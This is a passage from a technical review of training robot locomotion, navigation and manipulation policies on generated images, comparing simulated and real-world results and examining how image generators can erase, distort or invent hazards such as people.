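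The depth policy did as well as LucidSim on the obstacles, with 35 successes out of 40 against 34. LucidSim's advantage came entirely from the cone and the ball, where it succeeded 37 times out of 40 and the depth policy 29 times. This is about what one would expect, since getting over a hurdle depends mostly on its shape and distance. A depth camera would have been enough, without any generated images, for a robot that only has to get over obstacles.

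The randomized policy's failures are more directly relevant to safety. On the hurdles and stairs, it often failed to recognise the obstacle and walked straight into it. It had trained on the same kinds of terrain as the LucidSim policy, with corrections from the teacher, so the images probably explain the difference. Training on random colours and checker patterns had taught it to recognise orange well, but not the pattern on a soccer ball or, apparently, the front of a real step. The LucidSim policy recognised soccer balls in the usual black and white and in other colours.

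Yu and colleagues describe these collisions as frequent but don't report their number, speed or force. Under their definition of success, a robot that bumped into a hurdle and then scrambled over it would pass. All five tasks also reward going towards or over something. A policy that recognises a hurdle in time to jump it has some of the ability needed to avoid a toolbox on the floor, but nobody tested whether the robot would go around one.

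The comparison is also limited because Yu and colleagues trained every policy in simulation and none on images from a real camera. The trials therefore show that LucidSim's images are better than one form of randomized rendering, but not whether they are as good as real ones. Real images would be awkward to use in this training method because DAgger needs images of every situation the student policy gets into. A reconstruction of a real place can supply them, since a program can render it from any position. Yu and colleagues built such reconstructions but used them only for testing.

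### What the reconstructed scenes missed

For each task, Yu and colleagues used Gaussian splatting to make 3D models of three real places, such as a lawn, a laboratory and a marble staircase. Each model needed about 500 photographs. The phone app Polycam supplied a solid mesh for the simulated robot to walk on, and the researchers lined it up with the splats by hand. They then ran each policy 50 times in each scene, far more than would be practical on a real robot.

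The table below averages the three scenes for each task and sets them beside the hardware results, with the two hurdle tasks combined.

| Task | Randomized policy, reconstructed | Randomized policy, real | LucidSim, reconstructed | LucidSim, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer ball | 84% | 35% | 91% | 85% |
| Hurdles | 51% | 33% | 94% | 80% |
| Stairs | 83% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

On stairs in the reconstructed scenes, the two colour policies scored about 83% and 84%. On the real robot, one failed half the time and the other never failed. Someone with only the simulated scores could reasonably have picked either policy, without knowing that one of them sometimes walks into real stairs.

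Part of the mismatch comes from the scoring. The reconstructed tests measure the fraction of goals reached, and the stair and hurdle courses had three to five waypoints each. A robot that falls just before the last of four waypoints scores 75% in the reconstruction and zero on hardware. But scoring can't explain all of the mismatch, because LucidSim was scored the same way and its stair score was lower in the reconstructions than in reality. The two policies also performed about equally on stairs when measured by distance covered towards the final goal, at about 86% each.

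Yu and colleagues suspect that the randomized policy did well on simulated stairs because it fell into a repetitive climbing gait once it had recognised the first step. Such a gait doesn't help on a hurdle, where the robot has to time each jump, and tests in the reconstructed hurdle scenes did show that this policy was the weaker one. On the real stairs, its trouble seems to have started at the first step.

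The error was even larger for the soccer ball. The randomized policy reached 84% of the goals in the reconstructions but only 35% in reality. The ball was missing from the original scans, so the researchers inserted it into the robot's view with a mask from the physics engine. The inserted ball may have looked more like the ones the randomized policy had trained on than a real ball does. If so, the test did not show the ball realistically, even though the rest of the scene was photorealistic.

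The errors were also uneven. The reconstructed scenes overestimated the randomized policy's performance in all three tasks, by 18 to 49 percentage points, while their estimates for LucidSim were 6 points too high, 14 too high and 16 too low. A developer could have subtracted a constant error, but these errors varied and inflated the worse policy's results more.

The reconstructions exposed some faults that simple training scenes had hidden. The marble staircase had a railing, which the teacher had never encountered, and the teacher's score fell to 73%, while the LucidSim student scored 84%. A depth policy that could detect objects up to 5 metres away had trouble with chairs, walls and railings in the background, because it had trained among bare blocks. Limiting its range to 2 metres mostly fixed this, but it also means the policy cannot react to a person 3 metres away. Yu and colleagues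 caution that there is no general rule for deciding what a policy may safely ignore.

### The 2026 retest

*The Neverwhere Visual Parkour Benchmark Suite* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, September 2026) tested the LucidSim policy on hardware a second time. Its test courses for robot dogs are reconstructions of more than 60 places on two university campuses. All six LucidSim researchers took part, so this was not an independent replication, but the design was stricter than in 2024. The team set up four real courses, two with hurdles and two with stairs, and made a one-to-one reconstruction of each. They then ran the same policy ten times on each real course and ten times on each reconstruction.

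They also changed how they built the scenes. Meshes from phone apps often lack the fine detail that simulated contact requires, so they computed the mesh from the photographs with a slower, more thorough program. They then used the program's depth estimates to keep the splats close to the true surfaces. Ordinary splats can look fine from the head height at which a person takes the pictures but wrong from a robot dog's camera, which sits at about knee height.

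On hurdles, the policy scored 75% both in reality and in the reconstruction. On stairs, it scored 60% in reality and 85% in the reconstruction.

These figures measure the share of waypoints reached, on hardware and in simulation. The 2024 hardware trials counted only whether the robot got past the obstacle, a harsher standard because it gives no credit for climbing part of a staircase. Even so, the policy's score on real stairs fell from 100% to 60%. The courses were different and the 2024 figure rests on ten trials, so the drop doesn't mean that the policy got worse, but it does suggest that "climbs stairs" was too broad a description of what the first trials had shown.

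Chen and colleagues conclude that the visual gap is small and that Neverwhere is a meaningful proxy for real performance. They attribute the difference on stairs to physical complications that the simulator leaves out. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate physical causes from visual ones. Their conclusion about trends is harder to accept, because stairs were easier than hurdles in the reconstructions but harder in reality. The test also used only one policy, so it can't show whether Neverwhere would rank several policies correctly, which the earlier scenes had failed to do.

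The policy missed 15% of the waypoints on simulated stairs and 40% on real ones, so a forecast based on the reconstruction would have put the miss rate at less than half its real value. For a developer worried about accidents, this underestimate is the main problem.

### Training in reconstructed places

A developer might prefer to skip the text prompts and train directly in reconstructed scenes because they look so realistic. Chen and colleagues tried this with Neverwhere, using a privileged teacher and four rounds of DAgger. A policy trained in a single scene did well there but poorly in others, though slightly better in similar-looking ones, such as other outdoor courses.

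Training on several scenes did not fully prepare the policy for new ones. The researchers used 70% of the scenes for training and kept the rest for testing. On stairs, the success rate was about 50 percentage points lower in new scenes than in familiar ones, and for jumping across gaps it was about 10 points lower. When they combined the scenes from all tasks, the policy succeeded about 85% of the time in training scenes and 30 points less in new ones. Random crops, blurring and colour changes did not prevent the drop. All of these tests were in simulation, so success rates could fall further on a real robot.

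Chen and colleagues blame the small number of scenes, roughly ten for each task, and recommend Neverwhere for testing rather than training. Their result fits LucidSim's approach, which gives up some accuracy to get about a thousand different descriptions per task. But nobody has compared the two directly by training a policy on each with the same student network and running both policies on the same real stairs.

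Another option is to use many more scenes. *GaussGym* (Escontrela, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,500, taken from phone scans, existing datasets and Google's video generator Veo, which supplied caves and disaster zones. Splats are quick to draw, so one graphics card can run 4,096 simulated robots at a combined 100,000 steps per second. In the paper's comparison, LucidSim produces about three frames per second for a single robot. GaussGym's speed let the researchers drop the teacher and train the camera policy directly by reinforcement learning. During training, the network also had to predict the 3D shape of the terrain from its images.

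In simulation, a four-legged robot succeeded more often on tall stairs when its policy had trained on a wider variety of scenes. Its success rate was 94% with all the scenes, 84% with half of them and 67% with a tenth. A robot with no camera managed 74%, better than the one trained on a tenth of the scenes.

The policy transferred only partially to a real robot. Escontrela and colleagues ran it on real stairs as a proof of concept and published no success rate. The robot placed its feet less precisely than in simulation, and they did not test it on staircases that were not in its training data. They name camera delay as one of the difficulties. GaussGym produces training images much faster than LucidSim, but there is far less evidence that its policies work on real hardware.

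A narrower strategy is to train in a copy of the place where the robot will work. Chen and colleagues did this in QuadVerse with a Unitree Go2, which had to find a coloured cone outdoors within 25 seconds. It succeeded in 84% of 25 real trials, compared with 92% in simulation. Without the reconstruction of the site, success on the real robot fell to 36%. These results agree with Neverwhere's finding that policies do well in scenes they were trained in. The weakness is that QuadVerse treats the scene as static, so the copy does not include people who later walk into it.

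### Randomized images with knowledge of shape

Domain randomization itself has improved since 2024. In *GeoLoco*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot on rendered images with random textures, lights and exposure. The policy receives the internal signals of Depth Anything V2, an existing network that estimates distance from ordinary photographs, so it doesn't have to learn to interpret images from scratch. They kept this network fixed. Another component uses the robot's current posture to select the parts of the image that matter, such as the edge of the next step when a leg is about to swing.

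Images arrive ten times a second and the legs need commands fifty times a second, so the policy reuses the latest image until a new one is ready. During training, Liu and colleagues added random delays of up to 100 milliseconds. They also trained the policy to reconstruct a height map of the terrain ahead, much as in GaussGym, so that its internal representation would reflect the terrain's actual shape.

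On real stairs with 23-centimetre steps, the robot succeeded in eight of ten trials. A policy with an ordinary image network succeeded in four, and one without a camera in three. On a gap 25 centimetres wide, the scores were seven, four and zero. The ordinary network's result on stairs is similar to that of LucidSim's randomized policy, which succeeded in five of ten trials on a different robot. Randomized images may therefore have been only part of the problem in 2024, and the rest may have been that the network had to learn about depth from coloured blocks alone.

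Liu and colleagues' simulated tests support the same conclusion. Replacing the depth network with one trained from scratch lowered the success rate from 86% to 60%, while removing the visual randomization lowered it only to 84%. This smaller drop probably understates the value of randomization, since the test images came from the same simulator as the training images. Policies with real depth sensors or height maps still did better on hard terrain. On the hardest simulated stairs, GeoLoco succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 85% for the best depth policy.

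Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues (2026), in *ViSiR-Parkour*, go further and argue against using colour images for this kind of work, because generating varied images adds a lot of computation to training and a colour image doesn't directly give the height of an obstacle or the width of a gap. They instead use a learned program to turn pairs of images from a stereo camera into clean depth maps like those their policy receives in simulation. They also warn that the usual alternative, adding heavy noise to simulated depth, can make a policy overcautious.

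This argument is strong for stairs and hurdles, where the depth policy matched LucidSim in the paper's own tests. It is weaker for hazards that differ from their surroundings in colour but not in shape. In one of GaussGym's simulated tests, a yellow patch on the floor marked an area to avoid, and the robot was penalised for entering it during training. The robot walked around the patch with the colour policy and through it with the depth policy. GeoLoco lies in between, because it uses a colour camera but its training pushes the policy to rely on shape and disregard surface appearance. That makes it steadier on unfamiliar stairs, but might also make it less likely to detect a painted warning line or a puddle.

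## Results on industrial vehicles and robot arms

Idealworks, which makes self-driving warehouse vehicles, tested training with generated images on its iw.hub, which is already in production, unlike LucidSim's robot dog, which was a research machine. In October 2026, Abi Hana and colleagues reported that the success rate of the vehicle's learned navigation in a real building rose from 65.3% to 91.7%. Training in a digital twin of the building accounts for about two thirds of the rise, and generated images account for the rest. The policy trained on generated images also triggered more protective stops than the same policy trained without them, and took more than twice as long to react to a vehicle crossing its path.

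Three of the nine authors work for NVIDIA, which makes the iw.hub's onboard computer, the navigation software under test, and Cosmos. The other six work for Idealworks, whose own production system was the baseline.

### Three policies for one vehicle

All three learned policies use COMPASS, NVIDIA's navigation software, which has two layers. The base layer takes one colour camera image, a short stretch of route and the current speed, and returns a driving command. It learns by imitating a path-following program. A second layer then learns by reinforcement learning to correct the first:

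a = a_base + a_correction

The first policy, NVIDIA COMPASS, had never trained on data from the Idealworks building. The second was IW.COMPASS, called the twin policy below. The researchers fine-tuned its base layer on recordings from the building's digital twin and trained a new correction layer there. They built the third, IW.CE-COMPASS or the Cosmos policy, in the same way but added the Cosmos Transfer 2.5 copies of the recordings, so half of the frames were generated. Each copy took about 11 minutes to make, and the full set took roughly 150 hours.

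The path-following program drives at a constant 1 metre per second and never brakes at its goal, so the base layer doesn't learn to stop there. The correction layer, which trained on ordinary rendered images, has to learn that instead. The generated images may have helped the robot recognise what was in front of it, but the actions paired with them didn't include braking at the goal.

During training, each correction layer gained 2,000 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for a collision. Ignoring the smaller terms, a route with a 60% chance of collision still has a positive expected reward, since 0.4 × 2000 − 0.6 × 1000 = 200. Late in training, both layers mostly learned to drive faster. Collisions ended 21% of the Cosmos policy's finished training runs and 24% of the twin policy's, though these runs included the random actions that reinforcement learning uses for exploration.

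The training also left out people. The layouts of the digital twin contained only stationary pallets, boxes, dollies, forklifts and other iw.hubs. The base layer also learns to label parts of the image, but none of its seven categories is for people. The building has no traffic cones or fences, so the researchers replaced those categories with ones for iw.hubs and dollies. A policy adapted this way may have lost the ability to recognise cones, which it would need in a warehouse where they mark off a spill.

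### Success in the real building

The vehicle had four tasks, which were to cross an empty floor, drive along a narrow aisle, weave through parked robots and dollies, and cross a space while other iw.hubs drove across its path. Each policy attempted each task about 30 times. An attempt succeeded if the vehicle stopped within half a metre of its goal, and failed if it hit something or got stuck until time ran out.

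| Scenario | NVIDIA COMPASS | Twin policy | Cosmos policy | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty floor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Narrow aisle | 83.3% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stationary obstacles | 6.7% | 54.8% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Crossing robots | 71.4% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Average | 65.3% | 82.9% | 91.7% | 100% |

The 65.3% is the success rate of NVIDIA COMPASS, which had never trained on this building. The Cosmos policy's gain over it therefore has two sources. Training in the digital twin added 17.6 percentage points, and the Cosmos copies added another 8.8. This is easy to miss in the paper's abstract, which reports the rise in success relative to NVIDIA COMPASS but the halving of travel time relative to the twin policy.

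Most of the 8.8 points come from the course with stationary obstacles, where the Cosmos policy did 28.5 points better. With about 30 trials per policy, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 28.5 points.

The researchers repeated the stationary courses in the digital twin, running each policy 300 times on each course. Among the obstacles, the twin policy succeeded in 72.0% of simulated runs and the Cosmos policy in 71.0%. In the real building, they scored 54.8% and 83.3%. Abi Hana and colleagues conclude that the generated images didn't change how the policy behaves in simulation, but made it work better with real camera images. They caution against comparing a simulated score directly with a real one, because they could reproduce the object positions only approximately and varied them more in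 simulation.

Their conclusion is plausible, and it means a developer who had tested only in the digital twin would have had no reason to prefer the better policy. But the study trained each policy only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. It also didn't include a policy trained on simpler alterations of the same recordings, such as random textures, so the results don't show whether the realism of the Cosmos images helped or whether any second version of each recording would have worked as well.

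The production system uses lidar (laser distance measurement) and a map of the building, while the learned policies use a single camera and no map. The production system issues 15 to 20 commands per second, compared with 5 to 8 for the Cosmos policy. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle can travel 20 centimetres between the Cosmos policy's commands. Given these disadvantages, coming within 8.3 points of the production system is a good result for a camera-based policy. On a fifth course, with a distant goal hidden from view, the Cosmos policy succeeded every time when the production system's route planner supplied waypoints.

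### Collisions and protective stops

The iw.hub has a safety laser scanner that triggers a protective stop when something gets too close. None of the learned policies hit anything on the empty floor or in the aisle. The other two courses gave the following results.

| Measure | NVIDIA COMPASS | Twin policy | Cosmos policy | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per trial, stationary obstacles | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
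| Collisions per trial, crossing robots | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Protective stops per trial, stationary obstacles | 20.60 | 1.70 | 4.41 | 0.00 |
| Protective stops per trial, crossing robots | 1.71 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| Reaction time, crossing robots | 2.96 s | 2.72 s | 6.21 s | 3.14 s |

With stationary obstacles, the twin policy failed 45% of its trials without hitting anything, presumably because it got stuck. The Cosmos policy got through far more often, but it collided with things and needed the scanner to stop it more than twice as often. If getting stuck wastes a few minutes and a collision can injure somebody, the twin policy was safer on this course despite its lower success rate.

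The figure of 0.24 collisions per trial doesn't fit the study's definitions. A collision ends the trial as a failure, and the Cosmos policy failed only 16.7% of these trials, so it should have had at most about 0.17 collisions per trial. Perhaps some collisions were counted twice, or some trials continued after a collision. The rate is clearly above zero, but its exact value is uncertain.

The digital twin didn't predict this difference either. In simulation, the twin policy averaged 0.28 collisions per run among the obstacles and the Cosmos policy 0.29. The simulated runs didn't measure protective stops. On the real vehicle, the scanner may have prevented many of the twin policy's collisions by stopping the vehicle, but it evidently did so less reliably for the faster Cosmos policy.

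Reaction time is how long the vehicle takes to slow down or turn after an obstacle enters its path. At 1 metre per second, a vehicle that takes 6.21 seconds travels more than 6 metres before it reacts. Neither the twin policy nor the Cosmos policy had trained with moving obstacles in the digital twin, so such training can't explain why one was so much slower than the other. The longer delay didn't lead to more collisions in these trials, where each policy hit something in roughly one trial out of ten.

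Abi Hana and colleagues don't report how much distance the vehicle kept from obstacles, how often a person had to intervene, or how hard the collisions were. All the moving obstacles were robots, so the study provides no evidence about how the policies behave around people.

### Indoor navigation with filled-in scenes

A home has no fixed aisles, and few homes have a digital twin. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Image2Sim*, converted existing photographs and scans of nearly 20,000 indoor scenes into simulated places that a robot can move through. Most of these captures have gaps, such as the floor behind a sofa that nobody photographed. Image2Sim first represents the scene as Gaussian blobs and draws the view from the robot's position, then has a generative model fill in whatever is missing. The generator starts from

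z = A·X + (A·σ_small + (1 − A)·σ_large)·ε

where X is the view drawn from the blobs, ε is random noise and A shows how completely the blobs cover each pixel. Where A is near 1, the generator starts from something close to the original picture. Where A is near 0, it starts from strong noise and has to invent the content.

The program runs at about 40 frames per second, fast enough to train a policy inside it. Wang and colleagues used it to train a navigation policy on more than 10 million examples, including a round of DAgger. They then tested zero-shot transfer on a Stretch 3, a wheeled home robot with one arm. The robot followed a described path in 11 of 20 trials and found a described goal in 9 of 20. The best competing policies succeeded in 8 and 5 trials, respectively.

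The competing policies used different networks and training data, so the trials can't isolate the effect of Image2Sim's images. The team's tests in another simulator are better evidence that more training data helped, because the success rate rose from 46.1% to 66.3% as the training set grew to 10 million examples.

The robot came close enough to the goal in 14 of the path-following trials and 13 of the goal-finding trials, but in seven of these 27 trials it failed to end the run there. A policy that has trouble stopping at a destination gives little reason for confidence that it will stop for a person, although the two are different skills.

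The simulator blocks movements through solid objects and can let the robot slide along them instead. This keeps training runs going, but a real robot that slides along a wall scrapes it. The planner that supplies the correct actions does tend to choose routes away from obstacles. Wang and colleagues say the simulator doesn't support movable objects or interaction with people, and they report no collision counts for the real trials.

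### Robot arms in altered surroundings

For robot arms, researchers have mostly used generated images to prepare a policy for objects and rooms that look different from those in its training recordings. In *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, NVIDIA tested this with a two-armed robot that had to put an apple in a bowl and set the bowl down. People recorded 100 demonstrations by remote control, always with the same grey bowl, table and background. Cosmos Transfer 2.5 then made five altered versions of each demonstration.

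*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* compares three policies in ten settings, with three trials per policy in each setting. One setting matched the recordings. The others changed the fruit, bowl, tablecloth, lighting or background, added other objects to the table, or combined several changes. The policy trained only on the original recordings succeeded in 1 of 30 trials. Training with ordinary image alterations, such as random changes in brightness and blur, raised this to 5, and training with versions of the recordings generated with Cosmos raised it to 24.

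This difference is too large to be chance, but three trials per setting are too few to show much about the effect of any particular change. For example, the Cosmos policy succeeded in only one of three attempts with a beige tablecloth. It succeeded in all three attempts at what should have been a harder setting, with the same tablecloth, an orange bowl, and a purple mangosteen in place of the apple.

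The experiment measured only whether the task succeeded. The policy succeeded every time with extra objects on the table, but the arms may have bumped into some of them. The altered recordings keep their original actions, as in ROSIE, so the training that makes the policy reliable with a new tablecloth may also teach it to ignore a person's hand.

In *EMMA*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on more tasks and varied the share of generated images. They adapted Cosmos-Transfer1, the predecessor of the model above, to produce matching videos for three cameras at once. A two-armed robot had to fold clothes, put bowls in a box and throw bottles into a bin. Each task had 20 or 50 real demonstrations and an equal number of generated ones. The tests used four objects per task whose appearance was new to the policy, with ten trials for each.

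π0, an existing vision-language-action model, succeeded in 30% of trials when trained on real demonstrations alone and in 65% when trained on the equal mixture. The gain was largest for clothes folding, where success rose from 10% to 65%, and smallest for the bowls, where it rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. A newer model, π0.5, improved from 43.3% to 73.3%.

Dong and colleagues then varied the share of generated data while keeping the total fixed. Average success peaked at 50% and didn't improve at 75% or 90%, and bottle throwing got worse at 90%. They suspect that small visual or physical errors in the generated videos harm fast, precise movements most.

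They improved the results further with AdaMix, a method that makes the policy practise more on examples it handles badly. Halfway through training, each example i gets a score s_i between 0 and 1 based on how closely the policy's action matches the recorded one, how smooth it is and whether it stays within the limits of the robot's joints. The program then picks examples with probability

p(i) ∝ 1 + 10(1 − s_i)

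so it picks the worst example 11 times as often as a perfect one. With AdaMix and a filter that removed the worst videos, π0's success rate reached 79.2%, compared with 68.3% for the filter alone.

EMMA's closest equivalent to a safety measure is how often joints exceed their limits, which can strain or damage the robot. With AdaMix, task success improved by 11 points, but the robot exceeded its joint limits about as often as before, even though the limits were part of the score. The average number of video frames with a joint beyond its limit fell from 43.6 to 42.9 per run, but in the bowl task it rose from 60.0 to 64.9. Dong and colleagues do not report collisions or dropped objects separately.

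### Rendered, generated and real demonstrations

In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (June 2026), Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues tested a world-action model, which predicts upcoming camera images together with the robot's actions. They started with an NVIDIA video model that had already learned from real videos and trained it further on about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks. The images in those demonstrations came from a conventional simulator with domain randomization, so the model generates images only as predictions while it runs, not as training data.

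In 10 trials per task on a real Franka arm, the video-model policy lifted a banana 5 times, lifted a brick 5 times, opened a drawer twice and put a strawberry in a bowl twice. Its overall success rate was 35%, without training on real demonstrations. A smaller policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task averaged 25%, but Wang and colleagues offer this only as a reference point because the two policies differ in design and amount of data. Their experiment shows that a video model can sometimes transfer from rendered images to a real arm, but not whether more realistic training images would have helped.

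*DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to answering that, and also compares generated demonstrations with real ones. The system starts with a photograph of the robot's workplace. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rebuilds the relevant objects in a simulator and writes a program to carry out the task. The simulator runs the program with the objects in different positions and keeps the successful runs. An image editor then makes a realistic first frame for each run, and a video model renders the remaining frames.

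Wang and colleagues trained this video model on 1,884 pairs of videos. Each pair has a real recording and a simulated copy in which every visible object's outline overlaps the real one by at least 80%. They then trained policies for a two-armed robot that didn't appear in those recordings. The robot had to put a can in a tray, stack blocks and put a pen in a holder, with 30 real trials per task. The table gives the average success rate for the policies π0.5 and Diffusion Policy, which is a smaller network that produces actions by removing noise.

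| Training demonstrations per task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated, with rendered images | 12.2% | 27.8% |
| 50 simulated, with generated images | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| 50 real | 48.9% | 62.2% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated, with rendered images | 47.8% | 63.3% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated, with generated images | 72.2% | 82.2% |

The first two rows use the same 50 simulated runs and actions, so they differ only in their images. Replacing the rendered images with generated ones more than doubled π0.5's success rate and nearly quadrupled Diffusion Policy's. Realism therefore had a large effect on these tasks, at least compared with plain rendering. In a separate test with a new object, background or lighting, policies trained on generated images succeeded in 18 to 22 of 30 trials, compared with 2 to 10 for domain randomization.

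The policy trained on generated demonstrations had only two fewer successes than the one trained on real demonstrations, with 90 trials each. But with so few trials, a difference of 15 percentage points in either direction could easily go undetected. The demonstrations also differed in how the robot was controlled: people controlled it by hand in the real ones, and a program controlled it in the simulated ones. The program may have moved the robot more consistently, which would make the actions easier to imitate and could hide some harm from the generated images. A stricter test would train one policy on real recordings and another on generated copies of the same recordings.

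In a second comparison, *RwoR* (2025) turned videos of human hands into videos of a robot gripper. Over nine real tasks, a policy trained on these generated videos succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained on recordings made with a hand-held gripper. Here too, the two training sets contain different recordings. Both studies suggest that generated images can come close to real ones for ordinary tasks, but they compare success rates, not collisions or other harm.

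DemoFoundry's results also show why developers will want more generated data. With 200 generated demonstrations per task, π0.5 succeeded 85.6% of the time, well above its score with 50 real ones. Wang and colleagues estimate that a generated demonstration costs about $0.86 when made in batches of 100, compared with $2.42 for one recorded by a person. However, the system discards every simulated run that fails the task, so a run that stops early to avoid an accident would normally not reach the training set.

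### The studies side by side

The share of generated images below covers only the task-specific training data. Success rates aren't comparable between rows, because the tasks differ.

| Study | Robot | Share of generated images | Real-world trials | Success | Harm or collisions measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abi Hana and colleagues | iw.hub warehouse vehicle | Half of the recordings; none in reinforcement learning | About 30 in each of four scenarios | 91.7%; 82.9% without generated images | Collisions and protective stops, but not clearance or interventions |
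| Wang and colleagues, Image2Sim | Stretch 3 home robot | All | 40 | 20 of 40 | No |
| *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* | Two-armed robot | Five generated versions for each real recording | 30 | 24 of 30; 5 of 30 with ordinary image alterations | No |
| Dong and colleagues, EMMA with π0 | Two-armed robot | Half | 120 | 65%, or 79.2% with AdaMix and filtering; 30% with real data only | Only joint-limit overruns |
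| Wang and colleagues, world-action model | Franka arm | None; all images rendered | 40 | 14 of 40 | No |
| Wang and colleagues, DemoFoundry with π0.5 | Two-armed robot | All | 90 | 60.0%; 62.2% with real demonstrations | No |

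## How generated images lose, distort or invent hazards

Re-rendering and editing change the images but keep the original actions. If the generator removes a person, moves a step or adds a box, the training example pairs a picture of one situation with an action meant for another.

*RoboAug* (2026), a method that edits the surroundings in robot recordings, states the assumption behind keeping the original actions as

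π*(x_task, x_scen) = π*(x_task, x_scen′)

where π* is an ideal expert, x_task is the part of the image that matters to the task, x_scen is the rest, and x_scen′ is the rest after editing. The paper calls this a modelling assumption and does not claim that it holds for arbitrary changes. Nor does it cover edits to the task's own objects. As *R2RDreamer* (2026) points out, editing only the image cannot guarantee that the recorded movement still reaches the object.

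### Erased and invented people

Suppose a warehouse robot learns from 100,000 re-rendered frames. In 1,000 of them, the simulator puts a person in the robot's path and the teacher stops. In the other 99,000, the aisle is clear and the teacher drives at 1 metre per second. If the generator erases the person from 5% of the hazard frames, 950 still show a person and 50 train the robot to stop in an aisle that looks empty.

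An imitation learner that minimises squared error learns the average action for images it can't tell apart. For an empty aisle, that average is 99,000/99,050, or 0.9995 metres per second, so the wrong examples have almost no effect. The learner still has 950 correct examples of stopping.

But generators are probably more likely to erase some people than others. Suppose all 50 were workers crouching in dark clothes, the generator redrew them as patches of shadow, and 200 of the clear frames contain similar patches. For an image with such a patch, the average action is 200/250, or 0.8 metres per second, a speed the teacher never chose. A policy that picks the most common action drives on at full speed, and one that samples from the actions in its training data stops a fifth of the time. If these were the only crouching workers in the simulator, the policy also has no picture of one to learn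 from.

Invented people can do more damage than erased ones. If the generator paints a person into just 1% of the clear frames, it creates 990 images of a person that teach the robot to keep driving. The average speed towards a visible person, as a fraction of full speed, becomes

v(1 − h) / [v(1 − h) + (1 − e)h]

where h is the share of frames with a hazard in the simulator, e is the share of those hazards that the generator erases, and v is the share of clear frames in which it invents one. With h = 0.01, e = 0.05 and v = 0.01, the result is 0.51. The robot would approach people at half speed, or at full speed if it picks the most common action. Real hazards are so rare in the data that even a low rate of invention can outnumber them. The effect would be smaller if invented people looked different from simulated ones, for instance because they mostly stood in the background. Still, this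 is why the occasional cyclist in LucidSim's staircase prompt would matter in a robot that had to avoid cyclists.

In reinforcement learning, a robot that is penalised for hitting an object its camera image doesn't show cannot learn to avoid that object, and may just move more slowly everywhere.

### The documented faults

The table lists the main faults and the kind of evidence for each. The last column is inferred, because the underlying studies did not measure whether these faults led to unsafe behaviour.

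| Fault | Evidence | Possible unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes drift away from the simulator's geometry | Sample images; worse object detection in one test | The robot lifts its foot or brakes at the wrong distance |
| A person's pose or direction changes | An argument from how the controls work | The robot expects a pedestrian to walk away and doesn't slow down |
| The lighting changes but the shadows don't | Sample images | An arm that judges height from shadows comes down too fast |
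| An added object differs between two cameras | Sample images | The policy learns to ignore one camera and hits something only that camera shows |
| Objects appear, vanish or change shape in video | Failure counts for one model; sample videos from others | The robot grips too hard, or drives towards a person who has passed behind a shelf |
| Image translation deletes or adds objects | Sample images; lower grasping success | The robot keeps moving with a person in its path |

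For geometry drift, Yu and colleagues show sample images from LucidSim at several control strengths but give no error rate. *NeuralSRender* (2026) measured a related problem in driving. It re-rendered scenes from the driving simulator CARLA using different control signals, trained an object detector on each set of images, and tested the detectors on real photographs. The detector trained on plain rendered images had an average precision of 16.7, a score that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. The detector trained on images generated from depth alone did worse, at 14.7, but a fuller set of controls raised the score to 19.4.

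A second network, which labels each pixel as road, car and so on, did improve with the depth-only images. Its average overlap with the correct labels rose from 32.4% to 37.4%. Depth control may preserve large areas such as the road while losing small or distant objects, though the experiment doesn't show this directly.

Generated pedestrians and cyclists can have the right outline but the wrong pose or orientation. *BodyBridge* (2026) explains that a box or depth silhouette doesn't determine how a person's limbs are arranged, which side of the body is left, or which way the person is facing. Someone about to step off the kerb and someone walking away from it can have nearly the same silhouette. Common measures of realism score the whole scene, so they rarely detect the difference.

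RoboART is a system that edits robot images to predict where a policy will fail. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report that its edits can turn the light red or blue but leave the shadows unchanged. When they add a rubbish bin to a scene, its geometry is inconsistent between the overhead and wrist camera views because the image model edits each view separately. *Pose6DAug* (2026) describes the same weakness in earlier methods that paint new objects into robot recordings.

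Video models are least reliable when a robot touches something. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) shows an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles a different one, and reports that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. In *RoboWorld* (2026), scenes were typically stable until the robot made contact, after which the object sometimes fell apart or changed into an unrecognisable shape. A policy trained on such videos would get its least accurate information about the moments when it has to control force.

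Objects can also change while they are out of view. *MemoBench* (2026) tests video models on this and sorts the failures of one model, LingBot-World, into six types. In synthetic scenes, the most common were invented background (131 cases), objects that disappeared (85) and camera drift (72). In real scenes, the most common failure was that an object came back looking like a different one.

### Why image translation deletes things

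Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, warn that translating synthetic images into realistic ones may remove a pedestrian or shift a lane boundary, though they did not measure this. Six years earlier, Google researchers observed similar deletions in robot grasping research that used generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator.

In a GAN, a discriminator network learns to tell generated images from real ones, while a generator network learns to produce images that fool it. Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020) note in *RL-CycleGAN* that this training rewards the generator for any realistic image, even one that doesn't match the simulated scene. If an object is hard to draw convincingly, the generator can fool the discriminator more easily by leaving the object out.

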